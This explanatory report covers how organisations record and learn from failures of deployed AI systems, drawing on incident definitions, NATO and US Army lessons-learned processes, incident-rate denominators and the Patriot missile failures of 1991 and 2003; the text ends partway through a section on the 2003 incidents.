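# How organisations collect and learn from failures of AI systems in use

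## What it takes to learn from a failure

An organisation learns from a failure of an AI system when it records what went wrong, works out why, and changes something as a result. This work starts after release, once a user organisation, such as a hospital, an army unit or a taxi company, has put the system to real use. The vendor, which builds or sells the system, can inspect and alter the software, and the user organisation sees what happens to the patients, soldiers or passengers. Much of the difficulty comes from each holding only part of the evidence.

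Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have long monitored incidents systematically. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) credit this monitoring with safety gains in those industries. They argue that AI still lacks both the institutions to collect reports consistently and the methods to interpret those that do arrive.

### Why testing before release is not enough

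Before release, vendors run evaluations, which measure a system's performance on set tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that both look for anticipated failures under controlled conditions. Live use also exposes the system to attacks the testers didn't try and uses the vendor didn't plan for.

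Tests can also miss rare failures because they cover far fewer cases than real use does. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a speech-recognition tool drops a critical word once in 100,000 recordings. A tester who runs 10,000 recordings has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the error. A hospital group that records a million consultations a year should expect ten such errors. If the tester used clean audio, the error rate on a noisy ward could be much higher.

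Automatic monitoring of the live system helps, but it misses some failures. Vendors screen inputs and outputs in real time, run slower checks on whatever the first screen flags, and periodically review stored logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. That figure cannot safely be applied to hospitals, where the share that only a person can catch may well be higher because monitors do not detect a wrong word in a fluent sentence.

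Explaining a failure is harder than detecting it. An investigator needs to know what the user asked for, what permissions the system had, which version was running, and who approved any change to its safeguards. Different firms often hold the records of this information, and some records contain private data that firms are reluctant to store. Unless someone arranged to keep the records, they may be gone before an investigation starts.

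### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets common standards for its member countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of them, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm may be:

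- injury or damage to health, psychological health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. In this scheme, hazards include near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not.

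An invented case shows how incidents, near misses and hazards differ. A doctor dictates "do not restart warfarin" (a blood thinner), and the hospital's transcription tool writes "restart warfarin". If a nurse gives the drug and the patient bleeds, that is an incident, and a serious one if the patient dies. If a pharmacist queries the order and the patient doesn't get the drug, it is a near miss. The tool's tendency to drop short words is a hazard even on days when it drops none that matter.

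The bleed and the near miss have the same cause, so an organisation that records only incidents won't learn of it until someone is injured, even if its pharmacist already knew. The main argument against recording near misses is their volume, since almost any slip could have hurt someone and somebody has to read the reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

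Not everyone shares the OECD's definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts "near harm" as an incident, while the European Union's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. Two bodies' published counts of "incidents" can therefore cover different things.

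### From observation to lesson learned

Armies have the most explicit account of what should happen to a report after someone makes it. The process in the fourth edition of NATO's *Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) starts with an observation, which is a short description of something that went better or worse than expected. The person who submits it fills in a form with four parts (observation, discussion, conclusion and recommendation) and describes the sequence of events and the conditions at the time.

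An observation becomes a "lesson identified" when analysts have established the root cause, recommended a remedy, and named the authority that can order it. It becomes a "lesson learned" when someone has carried out the remedy and, where necessary, confirmed that it helped. By that standard, much of what organisations publish as "lessons learned" consists of lessons identified.

In a 2011 handbook, the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned divided the job into six functions: collect, analyse, share, archive, resolve and assess. Collecting produces observations, and analysis turns them into lessons identified. Resolving a lesson means getting the remedy carried out, and assessing it means checking whether practice or performance changed. Sharing makes a lesson available to people in other places, and archiving keeps it for people who arrive later. Neither moves the lesson to the next stage,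 but both matter a great deal when many organisations run the same software.

In practice, organisations rely mainly on four instruments to learn from failures, and each misses different things. A collection plan, written before deployment, sets out what people will record and who will record it. NATO allows anything from a short list of priorities to a detailed schedule, and advises planners to look up existing lessons first. A plan is especially useful for capturing evidence that would otherwise be lost, such as audio that a hospital deletes after a week, and for keeping a routine record of how often the system ran without trouble. It is weak on anything its writers did not foresee, so NATO also tells staff not to ignore lessons outside the stated priorities.

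Observer teams, who watch the system in use but neither operate nor sell it, can notice some of what the planners missed. A nurse who retypes every drug order because the tool is unreliable may have stopped thinking of this as a problem and would never report it, but a visitor will ask why she does it. However, visits are short, so a team will rarely see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 recordings.

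A post-incident review is a written reconstruction of one rare and serious failure, its causes and the remedies. It can go much deeper than a form or a visit by examining logs, interviews and the order in which people made decisions. But it starts only after someone has noticed the failure, and a single case does not show how common the problem is.

A searchable archive of failure records lets people who did not witness a failure find out whether it has happened elsewhere. A missing "not" that looks like a slip of the tongue in one hospital looks like a fault in the product when twenty hospitals report it. However, an archive holds only what people send in, usually in less detail than a review.

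### Coding the records

Twenty reports show a pattern only if a reader can tell that they belong together. Coding means assigning each record to fixed categories, and a taxonomy is the set of categories. Some taxonomies sort by cause and others by harm, so the warfarin case could go under "speech-recognition error" in one and "injury to health" in another. Sidhu and colleagues consider it useful to have both kinds, since they answer different questions. They worry more about conflicting definitions, because legal duties depend on those. Taxonomies can also become outdated. In an example from Sidhu and colleagues, most new incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based taxonomy written before the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. But if the archive revises its categories, the old counts can't be compared with the new ones.

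Two careful people may also put the same record in different categories. The usual check is to have both code the same sample independently and then compare. Raw agreement flatters them, because some matches happen by luck, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two coders sort 100 reports into "software fault" and "user error" and agree on 80. Each chose "software fault" 70 times, so they would agree on 58 per cent by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders may disagree because the categories overlap, which better instructions can fix, or because the reports contain too little detail to classify, in which case rewriting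 the categories will not help.

### Counting, and what to divide by

Counting incidents requires deciding what one incident is. If the same fault drops the word "not" on forty wards, that could be one incident or forty, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question as unsolved. The choice can affect the count more than anything else. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented two cases and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, because three of the 2025 entries were composites covering multiple cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

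Even a clean count says little without exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur. They separate three things that a raw count mixes up, and the relation between them is simple multiplication:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that people report

In a hypothetical example, a medical transcription tool handles 1 million recordings and draws 100 error reports in its first year, then handles 3 million and draws 200 in its second. Reports have doubled but use has tripled, so the rate has fallen by a third, from 100 per million recordings to about 67. Mengesha and colleagues would class this trend as "mitigating" because harm per exposure falls as exposure grows, even though more patients are affected.

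The drop is real only if people report as diligently as before. Suppose staff reported half of all errors in the first year but a third in the second, because they had grown used to them. The true numbers would be 200 errors in 1 million recordings and 600 in 3 million, so the tool would not have improved.

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that self-driving cars are the one AI field that largely avoids the problem of measuring how often failures occur, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In healthcare, he writes, the denominator could be the number of system outputs, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to an output, or the number of patient encounters in which the system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms give very different rates depending on which denominator is used.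 He adds that even a well-measured rate cannot show that the AI caused the harm. That requires a comparison with unassisted care, because people make similar errors, as when human typists leave out words.

A convenient denominator can also make an incident rate misleading. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's incident monitor, shows the number of reported incidents growing while their share of all detected AI-related events stays stable. The monitor draws on media reports, so the total number of events probably reflects the amount of news about AI more closely than how often people use AI.

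### Where one dropped word could disappear

The warfarin order, still invented, can now go through the Army's six functions. Assume the best case for the patient: the pharmacist catches it.

**Collect.** She phones the doctor, he corrects the note, and both go back to work without reporting the error, because nobody was hurt and the form takes ten minutes. The doctor may even assume that he mumbled. Most such failures probably end this way, and the hospital deletes the audio on schedule unless a collection plan requires keeping it.

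**Analyse.** Suppose the pharmacist does file a report. The doctor signed the note, so the analyst codes the failure as a user error and recommends that doctors proofread. The actual cause is a noise filter that, since a recent update, has clipped short unstressed words. Only the vendor's records would show this, and the analyst has no access to them. In NATO's process, a report can also stop at this stage if the responsible headquarters rejects the observation or its leaders decline to endorse the analysis.

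**Share.** Suppose instead that the hospital asks the vendor and learns about the filter through a confidential support ticket. Other hospitals running the same update aren't told, perhaps because the vendor is still working on a fix and would rather announce the problem and the fix together.

**Archive.** The hospital files the case under "medication", without the software version. Two years later a colleague searches for "speech recognition" and finds nothing. Similarly, users of NATO's own portal need help from its managers to retrieve rejected observations, or lessons that an authority has merely "noted".

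**Resolve.** The hospital cannot change the filter. The vendor can, but it has many other faults to fix and has received only one complaint about this one. NATO requires analysts to name a tasking authority, the body that can commit resources and order the remedy, so that the work is not assigned to someone who lacks the power to carry it out. Even then, the authority may note the lesson instead of approving it, in which case nothing further happens.

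**Assess.** The vendor ships a fix, and reports at the hospital fall from twelve a year to four. The fix may have worked, or doctors may have stopped dictating drug orders or filling in the report form. To find out, someone has to run recordings that contain the word "not" through the old and new versions and compare the transcripts with the audio. Until then, the hospital has identified a lesson but can't tell whether the fix worked.

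## The US Army's lessons-learned system

The Center for Army Lessons Learned, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, collects what US soldiers learn in training and in war and shares it with the rest of the force. The Army founded it in 1985, and its staff worked at first on the combat training centres, where brigades fight mock battles. According to the Center's own history, they first collected lessons from real combat in Panama in December 1989.

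The Center now runs a programme for the whole Army under regulation AR 11-33. The current edition, the U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022), covers operations, exercises, war games and experiments, and has no separate rules for AI. If an AI tool in a command post places an enemy battalion on the wrong side of a river, the report goes through the same offices as a report about a late fuel delivery.

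The Army's terms differ a little from NATO's. A reviewer first validates an observation by checking that it is accurate and relevant. The observation can then become a "lesson", which is either a best practice or an "issue", a shortcoming that keeps people from performing to standard. Like NATO, the Army uses "lesson learned" only when practice has changed.

The Army also formally defines a trend as three or more validated observations, from more than one source, within a reasonable period. This threshold is odd for AI tools because it ignores how often a tool is used. Staff who query a tool 5,000 times a week will make three complaints about almost anything, while a failure that leads to deaths may happen only once and never count as a trend.

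### Who has to take part

A 2018 directive freed commanders of brigades and smaller units from the requirement to send in observations, and the 2022 regulation keeps the exemption. The directive's title, "Prioritizing Efforts—Readiness and Lethality", suggests that it aimed to cut paperwork. Army headquarters can still order particular units to send in observations from a key exercise, deployment, test or experiment.

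Divisions, corps and the large commands above them remain in the programme. Each of the large commands must appoint and train a lesson manager and write a local procedure for collecting and sharing lessons. The U.S. Army's *Guide to the Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022), a 59-page companion, gives techniques for doing this.

The 2022 regulation is less clear about what units must send in. Most commands must "encourage" their units to file an after-action report within 90 days of finishing an exercise or operation. Only Army Futures Command, which handles experiments with new equipment under that regulation, must "require" one. Yet the regulation's inspection checklist lists the 90-day report as compulsory for every unit larger than a brigade, so a division could probably justify treating it as either optional or compulsory.

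The exemption matters for AI because many of the people who would use a new tool serve in battalions and brigades. If the tool misleads them, the Army may learn of it only if they report it voluntarily or an observer is present.

### Choosing what to look for

The Army decides each year what it wants to learn. Commands propose topics to the Center by 31 December, and the general in charge of the Combined Arms Center, the Center's parent organisation, approves a list around 15 February. After two more rounds of approval, Army headquarters publishes the annual plan by 1 August for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October.

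Much of the detailed planning happens at a yearly workshop. *Workshop develops 2018 Lessons Learned collection plan* (Stenson, 2017) describes one that drew more than 120 people from 44 organisations. For each topic, participants picked exercises to watch, named an organisation to lead and others to support it, and set milestones. Colonel Mike Pappal, the Center's director at the time, compared the work to planning reconnaissance, since the Army decides what it needs to know and the Center sends people to find out.

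Planning this way keeps an organisation from collecting notes that nobody asked for, but it is slow. A topic submitted just before the December deadline has to wait nine months for the plan to take effect, and by then a vendor may have replaced the model inside an AI tool more than once. Planners can reduce this problem by wording the topic around the task ("how do staffs check machine-written summaries?") so that it still applies when the software changes.

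The Center reviews the plan every quarter, and the Secretary of the Army or the Chief of Staff can order a special collection at any time.

### Writing the collection plan

A topic such as "command posts" is too broad for an observer to work from, so planners break it down into a written plan. The sample format in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Establishing a Lessons Learned Program* (2011) opens with background on the situation the plan covers. Its worked example, on the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, starts with where the quake struck, how many people lived nearby and how much it destroyed.

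An analyst who reads the notes two years later needs this background to judge whether a unit had planned badly or had no road to drive on, though people already on the scene may see it as padding. For an AI tool, the background would include the software version, the data the tool receives, its permissions, and how good the network was.

The next step is to write the questions and give each one an indicator, which is something an observer can see or count that would help answer it. For the question "Do officers trust the tool?", an indicator could be how often an officer opened the original report before acting on the tool's summary. Two observers watching the same shift could give opposite answers to the question itself, but they are more likely to agree on this count.

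A plan also has to name an observer and set a time for each indicator. In a manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2014) introduced a feature for collection plans in the military's shared lessons database, so planners can keep the questions in the same system as the answers.

### Observers and interviews

The Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL) sends observer teams, called collection and analysis teams, to major exercises and operations. The host command must support them when headquarters directs it to. In September 2022 the Center's main effort was a team in Germany observing US Army operations in response to the war in Ukraine. *New Products from CALL* (2022) reported that a third rotation of observers had gone out and that senior leaders were reviewing the first reports. The director expected approval within a few weeks to post the reports on SIPRNet, a classified network.

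Rotation brings in people who are not yet used to the place, but it reduces continuity somewhat. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also posts individual analysts to headquarters for longer stays. In a recruiting notice, it asks for officers from major to colonel and for senior sergeants to serve with corps headquarters in the United States and with the Army headquarters for Africa and the Middle East. An analyst who stays for months may notice that a staff has slowly stopped checking a tool's output, whereas a ten-day visitor would take this for the normal way of working.

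These observers are independent of the unit they watch but not of the Army. This could influence what they choose to record about an AI system that the Army is paying for and wants to succeed. It would help to include someone who can read software logs and has no job in the programme buying the system.

Teams gather most of their information through interviews. The Center for Army Lessons Learned distinguishes structured, semi-structured and unstructured interviews, and values all three for drawing out "tacit" knowledge, which people use but don't write down. A structured interview puts the same questions to everybody, so the answers can be counted and compared. An unstructured one lets a sergeant bring up a problem that nobody at the workshop had thought of. A semi-structured interview, which combines set questions with open discussion, seems the natural choice for a new AI tool, since planners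 will know only some of the likely failures.

Under AR 11-33, the commands in charge of an overseas region arrange interviews with key leaders, in person or over a secure video link, before their units go home. The timing matters because people move to new jobs once they are home, and their accounts start to converge on the version they have all heard.

### The after-action review

The Army's best-known method needs no outside team. In an after-action review, the people who took part in an event sit down soon afterwards and work through four questions:

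- What was supposed to happen?
- What did happen?
- What went well or badly, and why?
- What should we do differently next time?

A facilitator keeps the discussion on the event and tries to get junior people to speak, since they often saw things the commander did not. The Joint Chiefs' 2014 manual calls for a review after every significant military operation.

AI makes two of the four questions harder to answer. Suppose a tool that summarises incoming reports leaves out one saying a bridge is down, so the staff sends fuel trucks to the bridge. The people reviewing the incident can establish what happened. They may struggle to say what was supposed to happen, because nobody wrote down which reports the tool could drop. They also can't work out why it dropped this one. The model may have treated the report as a duplicate, or the report may have arrived in a format the software could not read.

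If the discussion stops there, the group will probably settle on the cause it can see, a staff officer who did not check. It would be better for the group to request the tool's inputs and logs from that hour before anyone wipes the system for the next exercise.

### Leaving out the names

Under AR 11-33, everything the programme publishes must "safeguard the identity and performance of individuals and organizations". For example, a publication may describe how a division lost track of its fuel trucks, but should not identify the division.

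Collection has to stay separate from inspection, and the people being observed have to believe that it is. An officer who approved a machine-written order without reading it is the best available source on why officers do that, but he is unlikely to explain it to a visitor whose notes could end up in his performance evaluation.

The Army inspects each covered unit's lessons-learned programme at least once every five years. An inspector checks whether the unit has a lesson manager, trained staff and a written procedure, and whether it submits its reports on time. None of the eight questions on the checklist is about how well the unit performed in the field.

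The protection covers published material, but not every note an observer takes. It also works poorly for prototypes, because when only one or two divisions have a new AI system, leaving out the name does little to hide who was involved. An editor can also make a record useless by removing too much, leaving only a statement such as "A unit had trouble with an AI tool." Editors can usually keep the software version, the settings and the type of headquarters without identifying a person.

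### A plan for an AI tool in a command post

The following plan is an illustration, not an Army document. In it, a division headquarters uses an invented tool in a ten-day exercise. The tool reads incoming reports and, every ten minutes, writes a summary of where the enemy is. The team consists of an intelligence officer from another division, a signals sergeant, a data engineer from outside the programme, and an analyst from the Center.

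| Question | Indicators | Observer | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is a summary wrong? | Errors in ten randomly chosen summaries a day, compared with the reports the tool received and with the enemy's actual positions in the exercise | Intelligence officer | Every evening |
| Who notices? | For each error: who caught it, how, and after how many minutes; if nobody did, which orders relied on it | Intelligence officer, analyst | Before the shift changes |
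| Do staff check before they act? | How often an officer opens a source report first, out of all the uses the observer sees | Analyst | Two hours by day and two by night |
| What happens when a data link fails? | Minutes for which the tool shows old positions without a warning; what the staff use instead | Signals sergeant | At every failure |
| Has the software changed? | Version, settings and data sources | Data engineer | First day, last day and after each update |
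| How much do people use it? | Summaries produced, and summaries opened | Data engineer | Daily, from the logs |

The first row involves two comparisons because a wrong summary can come from the tool misreading its reports or from errors in the reports themselves. In combat, observers might never find out which was the cause. An exercise gives them a rare chance to do so, because the organisers know where the "enemy" really is.

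Random selection also matters, because if the team examined only the summaries that someone had complained about, it would miss every error that the staff failed to notice, and those are the dangerous ones. Even so, 100 summaries is a small sample. Finding no errors in it would be decent evidence that the error rate is below 3 per cent, since a tool with that rate would produce an error-free sample only about 5 per cent of the time. It would not show that the tool is free of rare failures.

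The team would interview the staff on the last two days, starting with the night shift, and copy the logs before the headquarters packs up. Each observer would also keep a page for things the plan does not mention, such as staff taping a paper map over the tool's screen.

### The joint archive

Observations and reports go into the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS), a database that all the US services share. Some of its contents come from teams that the Joint Staff sends to study a subject, and others from reports that units file on their own (NDU Press, 2018). Officials are supposed to use it to store lessons and to track whether anyone has resolved an issue.

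Lessons in JLLIS can be hard to find. *Operational Contract Support* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, looked at how the military used the system for lessons about contractors. The regional commands and the Army used it to varying degrees. Users searching for contracting problems had no label to search by and no agreed place to look.

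Some lessons never reached the database. GAO's *OCS Lessons Learned* gives the example of US Army South, which passed its contracting issues to the command above it through after-action reviews but did not enter them in the database. The staff may have felt that they had done their job by passing the issues on, but a unit on another continent with the same problem would not have found them.

By the end of 2015, the Joint Staff had responded with a shared page for contracting lessons. It later added a standard format for the titles of observations so that searches would find them. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, which shows that the title format exists but not that units now find and use the lessons.

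The audit covered only contracting, but AI seems likely to have the same problem. A wrong summary could be filed under intelligence, a bad target recommendation under artillery, and a broken data feed under communications, even if the same tool caused all three. At the 2017 workshop, the Center was already training lesson managers to tag their uploads so that others could search for them. It also trained them on IBM's Watson, an earlier generation of AI.

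### Quick-Fire

A report may take 90 days to arrive, too late to be much use to a unit that meets the same fault next week. For quicker reporting, the Center has Quick-Fire, a system through which soldiers can submit observations directly. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024) describes Quick-Fire as handling an observation from receipt to finished lesson, with the Army's specialist schools and other offices responsible for each field delivering the lesson.

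The Center has moved Quick-Fire onto Army Vantage, the Army's data platform, and added generative AI. According to Hillner, in mid-2025 users could ask a question in ordinary language and get an answer drawn from observations, doctrine and the Center's publications, with links to the documents cited. The software could also draft after-action reports. The mobile version, probably the most useful to a soldier in the field, was offline. Plans for early 2026 included launching a new mobile app and adding the reports and video that observers produce at the combat training centres.

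Search of this kind could greatly help users who have struggled with the archive's labels, because a language model can connect "the map was wrong" with "icons in the wrong grid square" when a keyword search would not. The drafting feature raises more concerns. An after-action review is valuable largely because the participants argue about why something happened, and a fluent draft could end the argument early. A summary can also drop the one detail that mattered, which is the fault people would look for under the invented plan above. The links to sources help if readers follow them.

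A fast way to submit reports does not speed up every later step. Someone still has to decide whether a report is accurate, whom to warn, and who will fix the problem.

### Who has to fix it

Under the joint rules that GAO reviewed, organisations should resolve an issue at the lowest possible level. For example, if a headquarters keeps missing an AI tool's errors because nobody checks the tool at night, it can change its own routine by the next evening.

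Problems that a unit can't fix go to the Army Lessons Learned Forum, which has three levels. Staff officers work on an issue first, followed by a council of colonels chaired by the Center's director. The top level is a steering committee of generals, including deputy commanders from the organisations that in 2022 were responsible for supplying trained units, developing new equipment and maintaining it. The remedy can be a change to doctrine, training, equipment, policy or other areas, and Army headquarters monitors whether the change happens.

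This brings together people with money and authority, which many civilian user organisations never do. But the regulation places no duties on vendors. If the cause lies in a company's AI model, the generals are in much the same position as the hospital with its noise filter, except that they can pay for a fix or include in the contract the right to make one.

Older audits suggest that the last step, from knowing about a problem to changing practice, has long been the weak part. In *Army Training* (1993), GAO asked the Army to prioritise the problems that its training centres kept finding. Two years later, GAO's *Military Training* found that units across the services were repeating many of the same mistakes despite their lessons-learned programmes, and that some of these mistakes could lead to friendly fire. One large Air Force wing had recorded a lesson about radar systems that identified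 friendly aircraft as hostile, but had not sent it to its major command.

In that audit, GAO found that the Army analysed its lessons for recurring weaknesses, while the Navy, the Air Force, the Marine Corps and the Joint Staff did not. GAO also recommended that the services record all significant lessons from major exercises. That recommendation is listed as "Closed – Implemented", although the Navy and the Marine Corps replied that they believed their systems were already adequate.

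These findings are three decades old, so they can't show how often units repeat mistakes now, but senior officers still worry about it. Lieutenant General Michael Lundy, then head of the Combined Arms Center, opened the 2017 workshop by reminding the audience that their job was to change the Army and that collecting a lesson was not enough. The following year the Center published a paper called *Lessons We Don't Learn*.

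### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army could apply its lessons-learned system to a large trial of command-post software called Next Generation Command and Control. The software is meant to replace many separate programs with a shared pool of data and a set of applications that draw on it, some of them using AI. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a defence technology company, a contract worth nearly $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, with Palantir and other firms as partners. That September the division began a series of exercises called Ivy Sting to test the system a few functions at a time, with further trials planned for 2026.

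A serious problem became public within weeks, but not through the lessons-learned system. In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal memo in which the Army's chief technology officer rated the prototype "very high risk". He warned that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, responded that the review was part of a process that had helped sort and reduce the vulnerabilities.

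The memo dealt with security and did not measure how often the AI gave a wrong answer. Its second complaint also matters for learning, because if nobody can see what users did, an observer can't reconstruct which summary an officer read before giving an order. Two rows of the invented plan above would then stay empty.

The Center's open publications contain little about AI errors. Its public catalogue has many titles on drones and data, and in June 2026 it added a small-unit guide to training with new technology, but no title from 2018 to mid-2026 mentions artificial intelligence. There may well be more on the Center's restricted site, which is open only to holders of a Defense Department identity card. A hospital or police force with a similar tool could not look there, and neither could a vendor's engineer without a card.

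Prototype trials also risk leaving faults unrecorded. When the vendor's engineers sit close to the soldiers, they can fix a fault the same afternoon. This helps the division, but it leaves people little reason to record the fault for the next division.

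## The Patriot missile failures of 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Engineers wrote its target-classification rules by hand, and it used no machine learning. This report includes it because its failures in combat are unusually well documented. In 1991 a software fault kept a battery from firing at an Iraqi missile that then killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In both cases, someone had noticed the underlying problem beforehand.

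### The clock error

The Patriot's computer tracks a target by predicting where the target will be at the next radar pulse and searching only a small region around that point, called the "range gate". The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in that time puts the gate in the wrong place.

The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 1/10. In binary, 1/10 never ends (0.000110011...), just as 1/3 never ends in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. An online explanation of the arithmetic, *Round off errors and the Patriot missile*, gives the stored value as 209715/2097152. Each tick therefore lost a little time:

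error per tick = 1/10 − 209715/2097152 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, so the calculated time fell about 0.0034 seconds further behind each hour. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes the effect on the range gate.

| Hours running | Ticks | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
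| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is the time error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but its text gives an Iraqi Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last figure roughly 575 metres. Either shift is far too large, because Army officials told GAO that the radar could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours.

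*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why a slightly slow clock mattered. The computer needed the time between two radar pulses. If both times had been slow by the same fraction, the errors would have almost cancelled, and for pulses one second apart the gate would have been off by only about two millimetres. But programmers had inserted a more accurate time conversion in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. If Skeel is right, leaving the old conversion everywhere would have been safer.

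### Two weeks in February 1991

The Army designed the Patriot to move around Europe and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in one place to guard cities and airfields. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and Israeli users discovered the drift because they had attached portable ones. US commanders had decided against using these because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown.

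GAO gives the sequence of events:

- **11 February:** The Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Alabama that maintained the software, received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours.
- **16 February:** The office released software that corrected the time calculation.
- **21 February:** It warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, and told them new software was coming. It did not say how long was too long.
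- **25 February:** A Scud struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Alpha Battery, which covered the area, had been running for over 100 hours and did not fire.
- **26 February:** The corrected software reached Dhahran.

The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on Army documents that the Associated Press obtained, dates the software's arrival in Saudi Arabia to 24 February. Both dates could be right, since one is for the country and the other for the base. The newspaper also reported that the technicians sent operators no alert, which conflicts with GAO's account of the 21 February message. The difference matters little in practice, because the message gave crews nothing to act on.

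The user's report reached the right office with measurements attached, and the office had a correction five days later. Delivery was slow because officials had to arrange air and ground transport in a war. But the crews could have managed without the new software if they had been told to restart the system every few hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and cleared the drift by setting the clock back to zero.

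Officials did not send that instruction because they presumed that no battery ran long enough to need it. They had some reason to think so, since crews usually shut the computers off briefly after several hours, but the Israeli report should have made them check. Instead, they dismissed the Israelis' eight-hour run as atypical and never used the data to work out a safe limit. The calculation is simple, since 20 per cent in eight hours is 2.5 per cent an hour, or 50 per cent in 20 hours. Alpha Battery's long run must have begun around 21 February, the day of the vague warning. Officials could have learned that their assumption was wrong by calling the battery over the next few days.

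A restart would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might still have missed. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. Army investigators said they would never know the exact reason for the failure, though they thought the software was the most likely cause. GAO was more confident, having examined the code and checked the correction with its own calculations. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long use.

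### The British Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one.

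In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

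The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of its findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The board blamed the misclassification on criteria that drew on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. It thought the Army should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

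The crew had finished their training, but it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats but had not practised spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The crew also lacked information that other units had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they talked to their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. It had passed a check before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission.

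The American investigation, as reported in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), produced a much less detailed finding. It found that the aircraft's IFF had failed and that the Patriot crew had followed procedures. The reported finding didn't include anything about what to change in the Patriot.

The British board identified such changes but could not order them. It could only recommend that the American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on what the US did. The Royal Air Force could act directly on its own side, and the senior commander who reviewed the findings called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

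### The Navy F/A-18

Within days of the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes this change in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

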